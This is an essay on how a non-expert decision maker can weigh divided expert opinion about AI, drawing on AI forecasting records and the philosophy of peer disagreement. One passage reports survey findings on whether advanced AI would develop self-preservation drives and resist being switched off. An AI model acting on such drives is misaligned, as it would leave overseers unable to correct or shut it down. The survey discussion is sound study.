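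Most disputes about values also contain a dispute about facts. Some of the researchers who oppose speed may do so because they expect more accidents. To separate the two, an interviewer could ask both groups what they think would happen under fast and slow development. If their forecasts differ, research might bring them closer together. Any disagreement that remains when the forecasts match comes from how they weigh the consequences. Some philosophers think careful argument can find correct answers to questions about how to weigh consequences too, but even then a poll of AI researchers would be an odd way to find them. Researchers know more than the public about how AI works, but that gives them no special authority on how much a job is worth compared with an earlier cure.

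A single survey question can combine several of these problems. Michael and colleagues asked whether it is inherently unethical to develop systems that predict people's psychological characteristics, such as emotions and sexual orientation, and 48% agreed. Some respondents objected to grouping a passing mood with a lasting trait, and others said their answer depended on what information the system uses. The researchers could not tell how much of the split came from different opinions and how much from different interpretations, and they suggested dividing the question into several in future surveys. Some disagreement over values would probably remain even then.

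### An excuse for not investigating

People can avoid investigating a question by saying that it has no settled answer. A company that sells advice software may welcome the claim that nobody can say what "understanding" is, because it makes a request for tests sound naive. Officials who don't want to pay for a trial can use the claim in the same way. People have also been wrong about what science could never find out. In 1835, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, but within thirty years astronomers were working it out from starlight.

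People can mistake a hard question for one with no answer, and the best protection is to make them explain why they think it has none. Someone who blames a vague term should be able to list its possible meanings and say which of them make the claim true. Someone who blames future choices should name the choices and who will make them. Someone who blames the evidence should describe the rival explanations and say why no affordable experiment would separate them. Someone who blames a difference in values should first show that the two sides expect the same consequences. If an adviser can't give any such explanation, they have shown only that the question is hard. Working one out usually uncovers several smaller questions that research could answer.

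The opposite mistake can be just as harmful. If the minister promises to wait until experts agree on whether language models understand language, she may postpone her decision for decades because they disagree about what "understand" means. Her staff could find out in a few weeks how often the system gives wrong advice to claimants with unusual circumstances.

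## When neither half of the panel knows

The minister may ask a precise question with a definite answer and still get an even split, because most of her experts have no way of knowing the answer. Some will admit this, while others will write down a number anyway, often 50.

### When 50% means "no idea"

Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, psychologists who study how people judge risks, found that people who write 50% often mean "I have no idea", the everyday sense of "fifty-fifty", rather than a probability (*Fifty–Fifty = 50%?*, 1999). This habit produces a spike on a chart of everyone's answers, with far more people at 50 than at the round numbers on either side.

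Suppose 30 of the minister's 100 experts write 50%, but only four write 40% and five write 60%. If the 30 had weighed the evidence and found it balanced, more of their colleagues should have found that it tilted slightly one way or the other. The small number of answers at 40% and 60% suggests that many of the 30 had no opinion.

Experts who answer 50% because they have no idea can make a panel seem to have reached a balanced judgement. If 35 experts say 10%, 35 say 90% and 30 say 50% because they don't know, the mean and the median are both 50%, although nobody with an opinion holds that view. The distortion is worse for unlikely events. If 95 people put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and five with no opinion say 50%, the average is about 3.5%, and most of it comes from those five. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave an "even chance" to a tenfold speed-up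 in technological progress. That result may have the same weakness, because nobody knows how many of the researchers who chose "even chance" had a view.

One remedy is to ask a follow-up question, as the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, does after some answers of 50. It asks whether the person thinks both outcomes are equally likely or is just unsure. The minister could also split her question into three outcomes, such as seriously wrong advice to fewer than 1% of claimants, to between 1% and 3%, and to more than 3%. If an expert writes 50% beside each, the total is 150%, so the answers can't be probabilities.

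### Where people learn to judge well

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this disagreement made it unclear what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock then collected forecasts from nearly 300 such experts over about two decades and found that few could beat simple rules such as assuming that nothing would change.

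Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skilled intuition of firefighters, agreed on two conditions that explain why some experts do much better than others. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they wrote that the situation must contain regular patterns a person could learn, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, though they may feel just as sure. The paper concludes that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

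Forecasts of AI meet these conditions to very different degrees. Scores on established tests have risen fairly steadily, and anyone who predicts next year's score soon finds out how far off they were. But few people have made such forecasts for more than a few years, and the pace can change. It is harder to judge when AI will solve a famous open problem, because until recently there were no similar successes to learn from. Forecasters of human extinction get no feedback at all. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes extinction as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

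The minister's own question could meet both conditions. If her staff checked a sample of the system's replies each week, they would get prompt feedback on a task that repeats thousands of times. After a few months, the clerks who did the checking might predict the system's mistakes better than any AI researcher.

### Building AI and forecasting it

Researchers who build AI quickly find out whether a model trains properly or a new method raises its score. They get much less practice predicting what hospitals, employers or governments will do with the results.

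Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years machines would read scans better than they could. Hinton has since admitted that his forecast about their jobs was wrong, according to *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative news site Townhall. To forecast their jobs correctly, he would have needed to know what else radiologists do and how hospitals adopt new equipment.

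Other prominent builders have also made wrong predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 well-known predictions, five of which had come due by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four that failed included Hinton's, as well as predictions that by 2025 AI would write 90% of code and that it would be smarter than any human. But the site deliberately selects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe builders in general.

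Pass-or-fail marking also treats a forecast that comes true a year late like one that never comes true. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of LEAP's panel, looked at how late the forecasts were. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he finds that the companies' leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. Builders may therefore predict well what AI will soon be able to do, but poorly how it will change a profession.

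### Two forecasts about mathematics

LEAP's first surveys, in 2025, included two questions about mathematics whose forecasts can now be compared with results. One was about FrontierMath, a collection of hundreds of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems typically take a specialist several hours and sometimes days. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

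FrontierMath has several tiers of difficulty, so a forecast and a score are comparable only if they cover the same tiers. LEAP's question covered Tiers 1 to 3. Todd gives the 94% as the result for a forecast he made on that panel, so that score should cover the same tiers. The 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is for Tier 4, a harder set that LEAP did not ask about.

The problems also changed when a June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Before that, the best model in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3. An error in the answer key can make a correct solution count as wrong, so the corrections may account for part of the jump from 50% to 94%. The 19-point gap between forecast and result is therefore approximate. But the experts were trying to predict how well AI would solve problems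 of this kind, and they expected much slower progress than occurred. More than three quarters of them expected a score below 90% even in 2030.

The other was the question about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. The experts' median was 60%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 30% to 81%. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. He released the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it had passed several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September.

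An expert who said 60% leaned the right way, and the fact that the event happened doesn't show that 60% was a bad forecast. Its timing is better evidence. If the chance was the same in every year, 60% by the end of 2040 implies only about 7% by November 2026. Todd had given 7% for a later date, December 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off". He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

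A few people erred in the other direction. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that gave a 60% chance of one of OpenAI's reasoning models solving a Millennium problem during 2025. It also credits Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic, with correctly predicting that no single system would do more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. But in July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus wrongly called that forecast "pure fantasy".

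### What the 2022 tournament got right and wrong

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a broader check because it covered several subjects. In September 2025, its organisers scored the 169 participants on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had been settled. Their summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, describes forecasts that were too low for AI and too high for climate technology.

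Four of the AI questions were about a mathematics test, a general knowledge test, a reading test and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The biggest surprise was the medal, which AI won in July 2025. Experts had given it 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

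On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. The experts predicted more technological progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

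Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters could not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, but they would have been much worse at predicting the Olympiad medal.

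### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The website AI Digest surveyed a much more bullish group of 421 forecasters, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts for the end of 2025.

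| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (problems from hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
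| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted AI progress well on most of the tests, overestimated it on one, and expected far more public concern than there was. They underestimated revenue most. Epoch AI suspects that an out-of-date starting figure in the questionnaire caused part of the error, but revenue also grew almost fivefold in a year, while many of the forecasters had expected it to double or triple.

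On FrontierMath, the newsletter readers forecast better than more distinguished panels. They expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. In the second half of that year, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of LEAP's panel predicted. The readers may not have been more skilled. Most of them already believed that AI was advancing very fast, and on this question that belief happened to be right.

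LEAP's experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. Late in 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard coding problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. It solved five of the 15 problems, so a single problem changes the score by almost seven points. Another forecast, made in mid-January 2026, of how long a software task AI could complete that year already looked too cautious by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026).

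A few detailed forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Two of its creators estimated that measurable progress in 2025 moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to about 75% (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd finds that it has had none.

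### The midpoint of a divided panel

When experts disagree, the middle of their answers is a safe choice only if the truth lies between the two sides. On FrontierMath, a minister who planned for the range covered by the middle half of LEAP's forecasts would have seen the score pass the top of that range four years early.

Taking the middle of a group's answers helps when people err in different directions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. But the median can't correct an error that most people share, and experts are likely to share errors because they rely on the same evidence. In early 2025, everyone could see that AI had begun to improve faster the year before, but nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued,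 so forecasts made this way were too low.

Another common mistake was misreading how scores rise. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, because the score doubles in both cases. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects only two more will soon be making forecasts that are too low.

The minister should look at how the panel did on the most similar questions. If nearly all of its past errors on those questions were in the same direction, the truth may well lie outside both halves' current forecasts. Raising every forecast wouldn't solve the problem. Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low, but the same correction would have made the climate forecasts worse and led to predictions of economic effects that didn't happen.

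### From next year's scores to long-term risk

Forecasters' short-term records do not settle the argument about extinction. The tournament's organisers found that forecasters who did well on the questions already resolved were about as worried about the year 2100 as those who did badly, with every correlation close to zero. Epoch AI found something similar in the survey of forecasts for 2025, where people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

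One reason is that people can agree about next year's scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a company founder who expects human-level AI to take decades. They differ largely over whether high test scores show that AI is close to doing real work. The minister could not tell which of them is right even from a perfect record of predicting scores.

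The absence of a link may also be temporary. The settled questions cover only about three years, and on many of them forecasters could score well by assuming that little would change. The next group resolves in 2030. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

Short-term results matter to someone whose long-term view depended on them. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely because AI would stay weak for decades should now reconsider, but one who thought it unlikely because people will keep control of even very powerful machines has learned much less from a medal in mathematics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament did little to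 change each other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments.

### Do the skeptics know the arguments?

If neither side has a track record on extinction, the minister might at least ask which side has studied the question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had contacted. The respondents, most of them academics, rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety research and said how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

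The sample was divided on whether "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", with 43% agreeing. Field finds that opinions tended to cluster around two views, one of AI as a tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves and the other of AI as an agent that may develop drives of its own.

Many of the experts did not know the safety literature. Only 21% knew well or fairly well one of its central ideas, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of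 the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the cause could run the other way, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Similarly, people who can explain a horoscope in detail are more likely than most to believe in astrology, but their knowledge isn't evidence that astrology is true. The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so variation in one is associated with only about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers could produce much of that link by themselves, even though they made up only 9% of the sample, because they were both much more worried and much more familiar with the ideas than the others.

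People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The worried respondents, for their part, were slightly less familiar with the practical side of machine learning.

Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention extinction. Views barely changed, whichever text they read. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of skepticism, the warnings should have had some effect. However, a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the survey could have detected only a large change. A university could run a stronger test by randomly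 assigning students to a full course on AI safety or another subject and comparing their views a year later.

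## What a non-expert should believe when experts disagree

The minister can't become an AI researcher before she has to decide, so she needs a way to judge experts whose reasoning she can't check. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can ever have good reason to trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use, and an even split removes only one.

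### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A non-expert can start with the arguments the experts exchange. Much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements. A non-expert can't check whether these are true or judge how strongly they support the conclusion, so a minister who watches two researchers debate is unlikely to learn directly who is right. But she may notice that one researcher answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a sign, though not a conclusive one, of greater expertise. He puts less trust in quick, smooth replies, because a practised debater can produce those without knowing more. The minister can still use this evidence when a panel is evenly split. She could collect it by having each side answer the other's objections in writing, where a smooth manner helps less.

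When experts are evenly split, a non-expert can't decide whom to believe by counting the experts on each side. A small majority doesn't settle the matter either, because the smaller group may still provide stronger evidence if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. Goldman would not tell a novice to trust creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

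An outsider can also ask what other experts think of the two rivals, or look at the rivals' degrees and posts, which reflect how institutions have judged them. Experts who are divided on a question may still agree about who is competent to answer it, so this evidence can help even when the panel is evenly split. It is weakest when each camp trains and promotes its own members, because credentials then reflect the same division. The minister might learn more by asking experts which of their opponents they most respect.

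Experts' interests and biases are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may mostly sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well. This kind of evidence helps less when both sides face pressures, as company researchers and academics do in AI.

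Goldman thinks past performance may be the best evidence of which expert to believe. Many statements that only experts can judge today will be easy for a novice to check later. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which anyone there will be able to check on the day. Someone who keeps answering such questions correctly, especially when there are many possible answers, probably knows something that others don't. An even split among experts doesn't affect their track records, but those records cover only questions whose answers are already known. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was almost no help in identifying who was right about extinction.

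*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and recommends giving up the problem as Goldman framed it, because novices who try to pick the better expert won't reliably end up with a better-justified opinion. The minister should take that warning seriously whenever she has little evidence about the experts.

### Equal weight

Philosophers have mostly studied how the experts themselves should respond to disagreement. Their central case is a dispute between epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally able to judge a question. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes five friends who add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. One diner calculates in her head that each owes $43, but a friend gets $45. The two have often done this before, and each has been right equally often when they disagreed.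 Neither is unusually tired tonight or has drunk more than the other. Christensen concludes that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

On the equal weight view, people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. Elga (2007) argues for this in *Reflection and Disagreement* with the example of two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning who won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements she could conclude that she had been right about 70 times and was much the better judge. But she has only compared her opinions with her friend's, which is no evidence that hers are better.

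The equal weight view allows people to give some opinions more weight than others. In Elga's refined version, a person who disagrees with a friend should ask what chance she would have given herself of being right, before she worked through the question, if she had known that they would disagree in these circumstances. If it is a hot day and her friend can't think straight in the heat, the answer might be 80%.

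The refinement also applies when a friend says each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. Before doing the sum, the diner would have expected any answer that struck her as absurd to be wrong. Christensen's slightly different reason is that checking a share against the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend has probably not made that check.

### Does the original evidence still count?

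In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly objects that the equal weight view makes the experts' evidence irrelevant once they have announced their opinions. For example, two peers might share evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although only one made a mistake.

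In another of Kelly's cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two peers misjudge it and say 70% and 90%. They share their estimates and settle on 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable credence for both. Kelly finds it implausible that two people can make their baseless opinions reasonable just by exchanging them.

Kelly's alternative is the total evidence view, which counts both the original evidence and the opinions of peers. On this view, experts still have to take disagreement into account. A mathematician who finds a valid proof, and then sees one colleague after another reject it, should become less certain of her result. She is right, but she can't rule out that she made a mistake.

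On this view, when only two experts disagree, strong evidence can outweigh what either of them thinks. As more independent peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more, until the original evidence hardly matters. Kelly accepts that if an infinite number of independent peers divided evenly, all of them should suspend judgement. His view and the equal weight view therefore have nearly the same implications for members of a large, evenly split panel, as long as they reached their opinions independently.

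### Standing firm

Some philosophers think an expert may keep her opinion unchanged when other experts disagree. Kelly argued in an earlier paper that someone who had judged the evidence correctly need not change her mind. Christensen replies with the example of a diner who calculates her share of the bill as $43, while 17 people who are excellent at arithmetic all get $45. He argues that it would be irrational for her to stay just as confident, even if $43 later turned out to be correct.

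Lackey (2010) takes a position in between in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*. She allows people to stand firm if their confidence is high and justified and they know something about their own state of mind that they don't know about the other person's. A diner knows that she isn't joking, for example, but can't be as sure about the friend who says $450. In *What should we do when we disagree?*, published the same year, Lackey argues that both camps have trouble with disagreements among more than two people. Philosophers who favour standing firm can't explain why many independent opponents should eventually change a person's mind. Those who favour moving towards a peer give a lone dissenter too much influence when many other peers agree.

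Another defence of standing firm is that the same evidence may reasonably support more than one level of confidence. Christensen tests this idea with an example of two doctors who have studied the same patient. One gives diagnosis A a probability of 65% and diagnosis B 35%, and the other gives the reverse. The treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. If the first doctor admits that her colleague's opinion has as much support as her own, she will struggle to justify ordering that treatment. Christensen assumed in that paper that there is one best response to any body of evidence, but he later told 3:16, an online magazine, that he now considers this a largely separate issue.

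### Why a policymaker is in a different position

The minister has less expertise than the panel, so she is more like a stranger at the next table who can't see the restaurant bill and hears one diner say that each person's share is $43 and another say $45. The stranger has no calculation of his own, so if he knows nothing else about the two diners, he should give their answers equal weight. He might even have to take an answer of $450 seriously, because he doesn't know that it exceeds the total bill.

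Much of the philosophers' dispute is about how much weight experts should give their own reading of the evidence relative to a colleague's, so it doesn't apply to someone who can't assess the evidence. Kelly agrees that if an outsider knows only that one well-informed person gives a claim a 20% chance of being true and another gives it 80%, 50% is at least as reasonable as any other estimate.

Standing firm in a disagreement is hard to defend when you know very little about the subject. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* describes two people who know little about economics and disagree over whether Liberia's dependence on US currency weakens the dollar. Once they see how poor their reasons are, both should suspend belief. A minister who skims two briefing papers on language models and sides with the more persuasive one is not much better placed.

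But the decision maker may know things that the AI researchers don't, such as how often similar government systems have failed and how many claimants appeal against bad advice. She has no reason to give up that knowledge because the researchers disagree about something else.

### Would equal weight lead to doubt about everything?

Intelligent, well-informed people disagree about politics, ethics, religion and philosophy. If it is irrational to keep a belief when a peer disagrees, people may have to give up most of their convictions on these subjects. *Disagreement* (King, 2012) describes this as a prominent argument for a kind of skepticism.

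Elga replies that people have fewer peers than they think. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these, so she has reason to expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too. Ann therefore doesn't have to treat Beth as a peer on abortion, however clever and well informed Beth is. An arithmetic problem is different, because Ann can judge Beth's ability without taking a position on anything they dispute.

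This reply lets Ann keep her convictions, but Beth can use it to dismiss Ann in the same way. Two camps of AI researchers who disagree about a group of related questions could each dismiss the other half of their field. The reply also doesn't help the minister. If she has no opinions on the related technical questions, she can't rank the experts by their answers, and if she does have some, they are probably less reliable than the experts'.

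Christensen largely accepts the skeptical consequence, but thinks it is limited. Peers seldom disagree about most of mathematics, science and everyday life. They disagree most where the evidence is poor or where people are bad at judging it, and he thinks people should be less confident there. He grants that research may go better when investigators believe strongly in their favourite theories, but says this wouldn't make their confidence rational. On this view, the minister's doubts about whether language models understand language need not make her doubt a careful count of the system's mistakes.

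Critics of the skeptical argument have also replied that the number of people who hold a view matters, because a majority can be more likely to be right than its individual members. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) examines this reply. The reply can't support either side of an even split, because neither side is a majority.

### Does the equal weight view undermine itself?

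Weatherson points out that philosophers who are peers disagree about the equal weight view itself. Those who accept the view should therefore move towards those who reject it, and could end up no longer believing it.

Christensen anticipated this. He said that if half of his peers read his paper carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to think the mistake was theirs, he should become less confident in its conclusions. His admission is consistent, and a view can be true even if nobody is entitled to be sure of it. But someone who only half believes the equal weight view has no clear rule to follow when a peer disagrees.

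Elga offered a different reply in 2010. He argued that no basic rule for forming beliefs can coherently require people to abandon it, so the view should make an exception for disputes about how to respond to disagreement. He defended this exception, which may look convenient, by arguing that every rival rule would need one too. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View* (2009), distinguishes between knowledge from reports and knowledge by direct acquaintance. He uses this distinction to explain why some apparent peers don't deserve equal weight, and then to answer the charge of self-defeat.

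The minister doesn't have to be certain of the equal weight view to treat two equally qualified experts alike, because its main rivals have similar implications for someone who knows only the experts' opinions.

### Experts who follow one another

An even count can hide a large difference in how many separate opinions there are on each side. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. To show that their agreement adds nothing, he uses the likelihood ratio. If an outsider already knows that expert X believes a claim, learning that expert Y agrees multiplies the odds of the claim by

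P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false)

If Y blindly follows X, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether X is right. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right. If Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 60% of the time when X is wrong, Y's agreement raises the odds by half (90/60 = 1.5). Y's agreement might add evidence because Y ran a separate experiment, or looked for flaws in X's reasons and found none.

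Kelly gives a real example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Philosophers have argued over whether there is an important difference between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which also depend on the world. Cohen noticed that, in his generation, almost all philosophers who trained at Oxford thought there was, while most who trained at Harvard thought there wasn't. Students had apparently followed their teachers. Kelly concludes that the large number of people on each side should carry little weight.

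Suppose ten of the minister's experts split 5 to 5 on whether her system is dangerous, and an independent expert is right 60% of the time. If the five who say yes worked independently, but the five who say no are all repeating one teacher's view, the minister should count the vote as 5 to 1. A 5 to 1 vote multiplies the odds of danger by 1.5^4, or about 5, which would raise a 10% probability of danger to 36%. The correlation formula for shared errors makes a similar adjustment when experts depend on one another only partly.

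Coady, in *When experts disagree*, says that Goldman's principle that followers count for nothing is not true in general. For example, if many sensible people compared several teachers and independently chose the same one, their choice would be evidence that this teacher is reliable, even if they have repeated the teacher's opinions ever since. In 2013, Lackey argued that it is hard to find any kind of dependence that would make a peer's opinion worthless. Someone who learned a view from a teacher may still be alert to signs that the teacher is unreliable, and someone who would miss every such sign would hardly count as a peer.

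Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, proposes a test that doesn't require knowing who influenced whom. If an outsider could have been certain in advance that twenty thinkers would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief counts for no more than the belief of one of them. The minister could apply this test before she opens the replies. If she is almost sure that ten researchers from the same laboratory will vote the same way, she should count their votes as little more than one.

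### A single number or a range

A person can respond to a split with a sharp credence, such as exactly 50%, or an imprecise one, such as 30% to 70%. Christensen notes that the evidence could support one particular range as the right response, so an imprecise credence need not mean that any number in the range is as good as another.

The main reason to give a range of probabilities is that a single figure of 50% can make ignorance look like knowledge. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times and seen 500 heads has good reason to give heads 50% on the next toss. The minister has nothing like that evidence about her system. If she chooses 50% only because there are two possible answers, she should presumably give each answer a third when someone divides the same question into three possible answers.

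Defenders of sharp credences reply that the two kinds of 50% differ in how easily they change. After a thousand tosses, one more head should barely change the estimate. If someone knows nothing about a coin and treats every possible bias as equally likely, a single head should raise the estimate from 50% to 67%. The minister could use one number and separately record how much evidence it would take to change that number.

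In 2010, Elga used a pair of bets to argue for sharp credences, which are single probabilities rather than ranges. One bet pays $15 if a claim is false and costs $10 if it is true, while the other pays $15 if the claim is true and costs $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. Every sharp credence makes at least one of them attractive, but someone with a range of 30% to 70% may turn down both, because each has an expected loss at one end of the range. How to act on a range is a question for decision theory, and defenders of ranges can answer that people should judge the two bets together.

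Ranges also have a problem called dilation, in which learning something makes a range wider. Suppose a trial has shown whether the minister's system is dangerous, but the result is still secret, and her credence in danger runs from 30% to 70%. An official who knows the result tosses a fair coin out of her sight, so her credence in heads is 50%. The official then tells her only that the coin and the trial "match", meaning either that the coin landed heads and the system is dangerous, or that it landed tails and the system is safe. Heads is now as probable as danger, so her credence in heads widens from 50% to a range of 30% to 70%.

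If the official had told her that the coin and the trial did not match, her probability for heads would have equaled her probability for safety, which also ranges from 30% to 70%. So she knows in advance that either message will make her probability for heads less definite. If she instead gave danger a single probability of 30%, one message would lower her probability for heads to 30% and the other would raise it to 70%, which seems much less strange. Defenders of ranges reply that it is correct for her probability for heads to widen into a range, because the message links a coin she understood to a question she doesn't.

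A range that includes every credence between 0% and 100% has the further disadvantage that no ordinary evidence can narrow it, because some of those credences are so close to 0% or 100% that the evidence hardly moves them. A minister who responds to a split panel by ruling nothing out could run many trials and still have the same range. She would do better to exclude the extremes from the start, for example by using the failure rates of comparable systems.

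### What the positions agree on

These philosophers disagree about how far an expert should move towards a colleague's view, but none of them gives a non-expert good reason to be confident that one half of an evenly split panel is right just because she finds its arguments more convincing. She can lean towards one side if its members have a better record on similar questions, have less to gain from their answer, or reached it more independently.

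None of these positions requires her to ignore what else she knows and believe 50%. If she started at 10%, based on the failure rate of comparable systems, a tied vote can leave her there. But if the experts have already taken that failure rate into account, and half of them give a probability of 20% and the other half 80%, her estimate is lower than any of theirs. To keep it, she would need evidence that they had all made the same mistake. Without that evidence, she should move towards the middle of their answers or adopt a range that covers them.

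## Combining divided opinions into one probability

If the minister decides to move towards the middle of her experts' answers, she still has to choose a rule for pooling them, which means combining their probabilities into one. Three rules are common, and they can give very different results for the same divided panel.

### Three ways to find the middle

Suppose half of a decision maker's 100 experts put the chance that her system is dangerous at 2%, and the other half put it at 50%. The linear average is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts, which is 26%.

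The geometric mean of odds turns each probability p into odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n experts together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability. If half the experts say 2% (odds of 1 to 49) and half say 50% (odds of 1 to 1), the pooled odds are the square root of 1/49 × 1, or 1/7, which is a probability of 12.5%.

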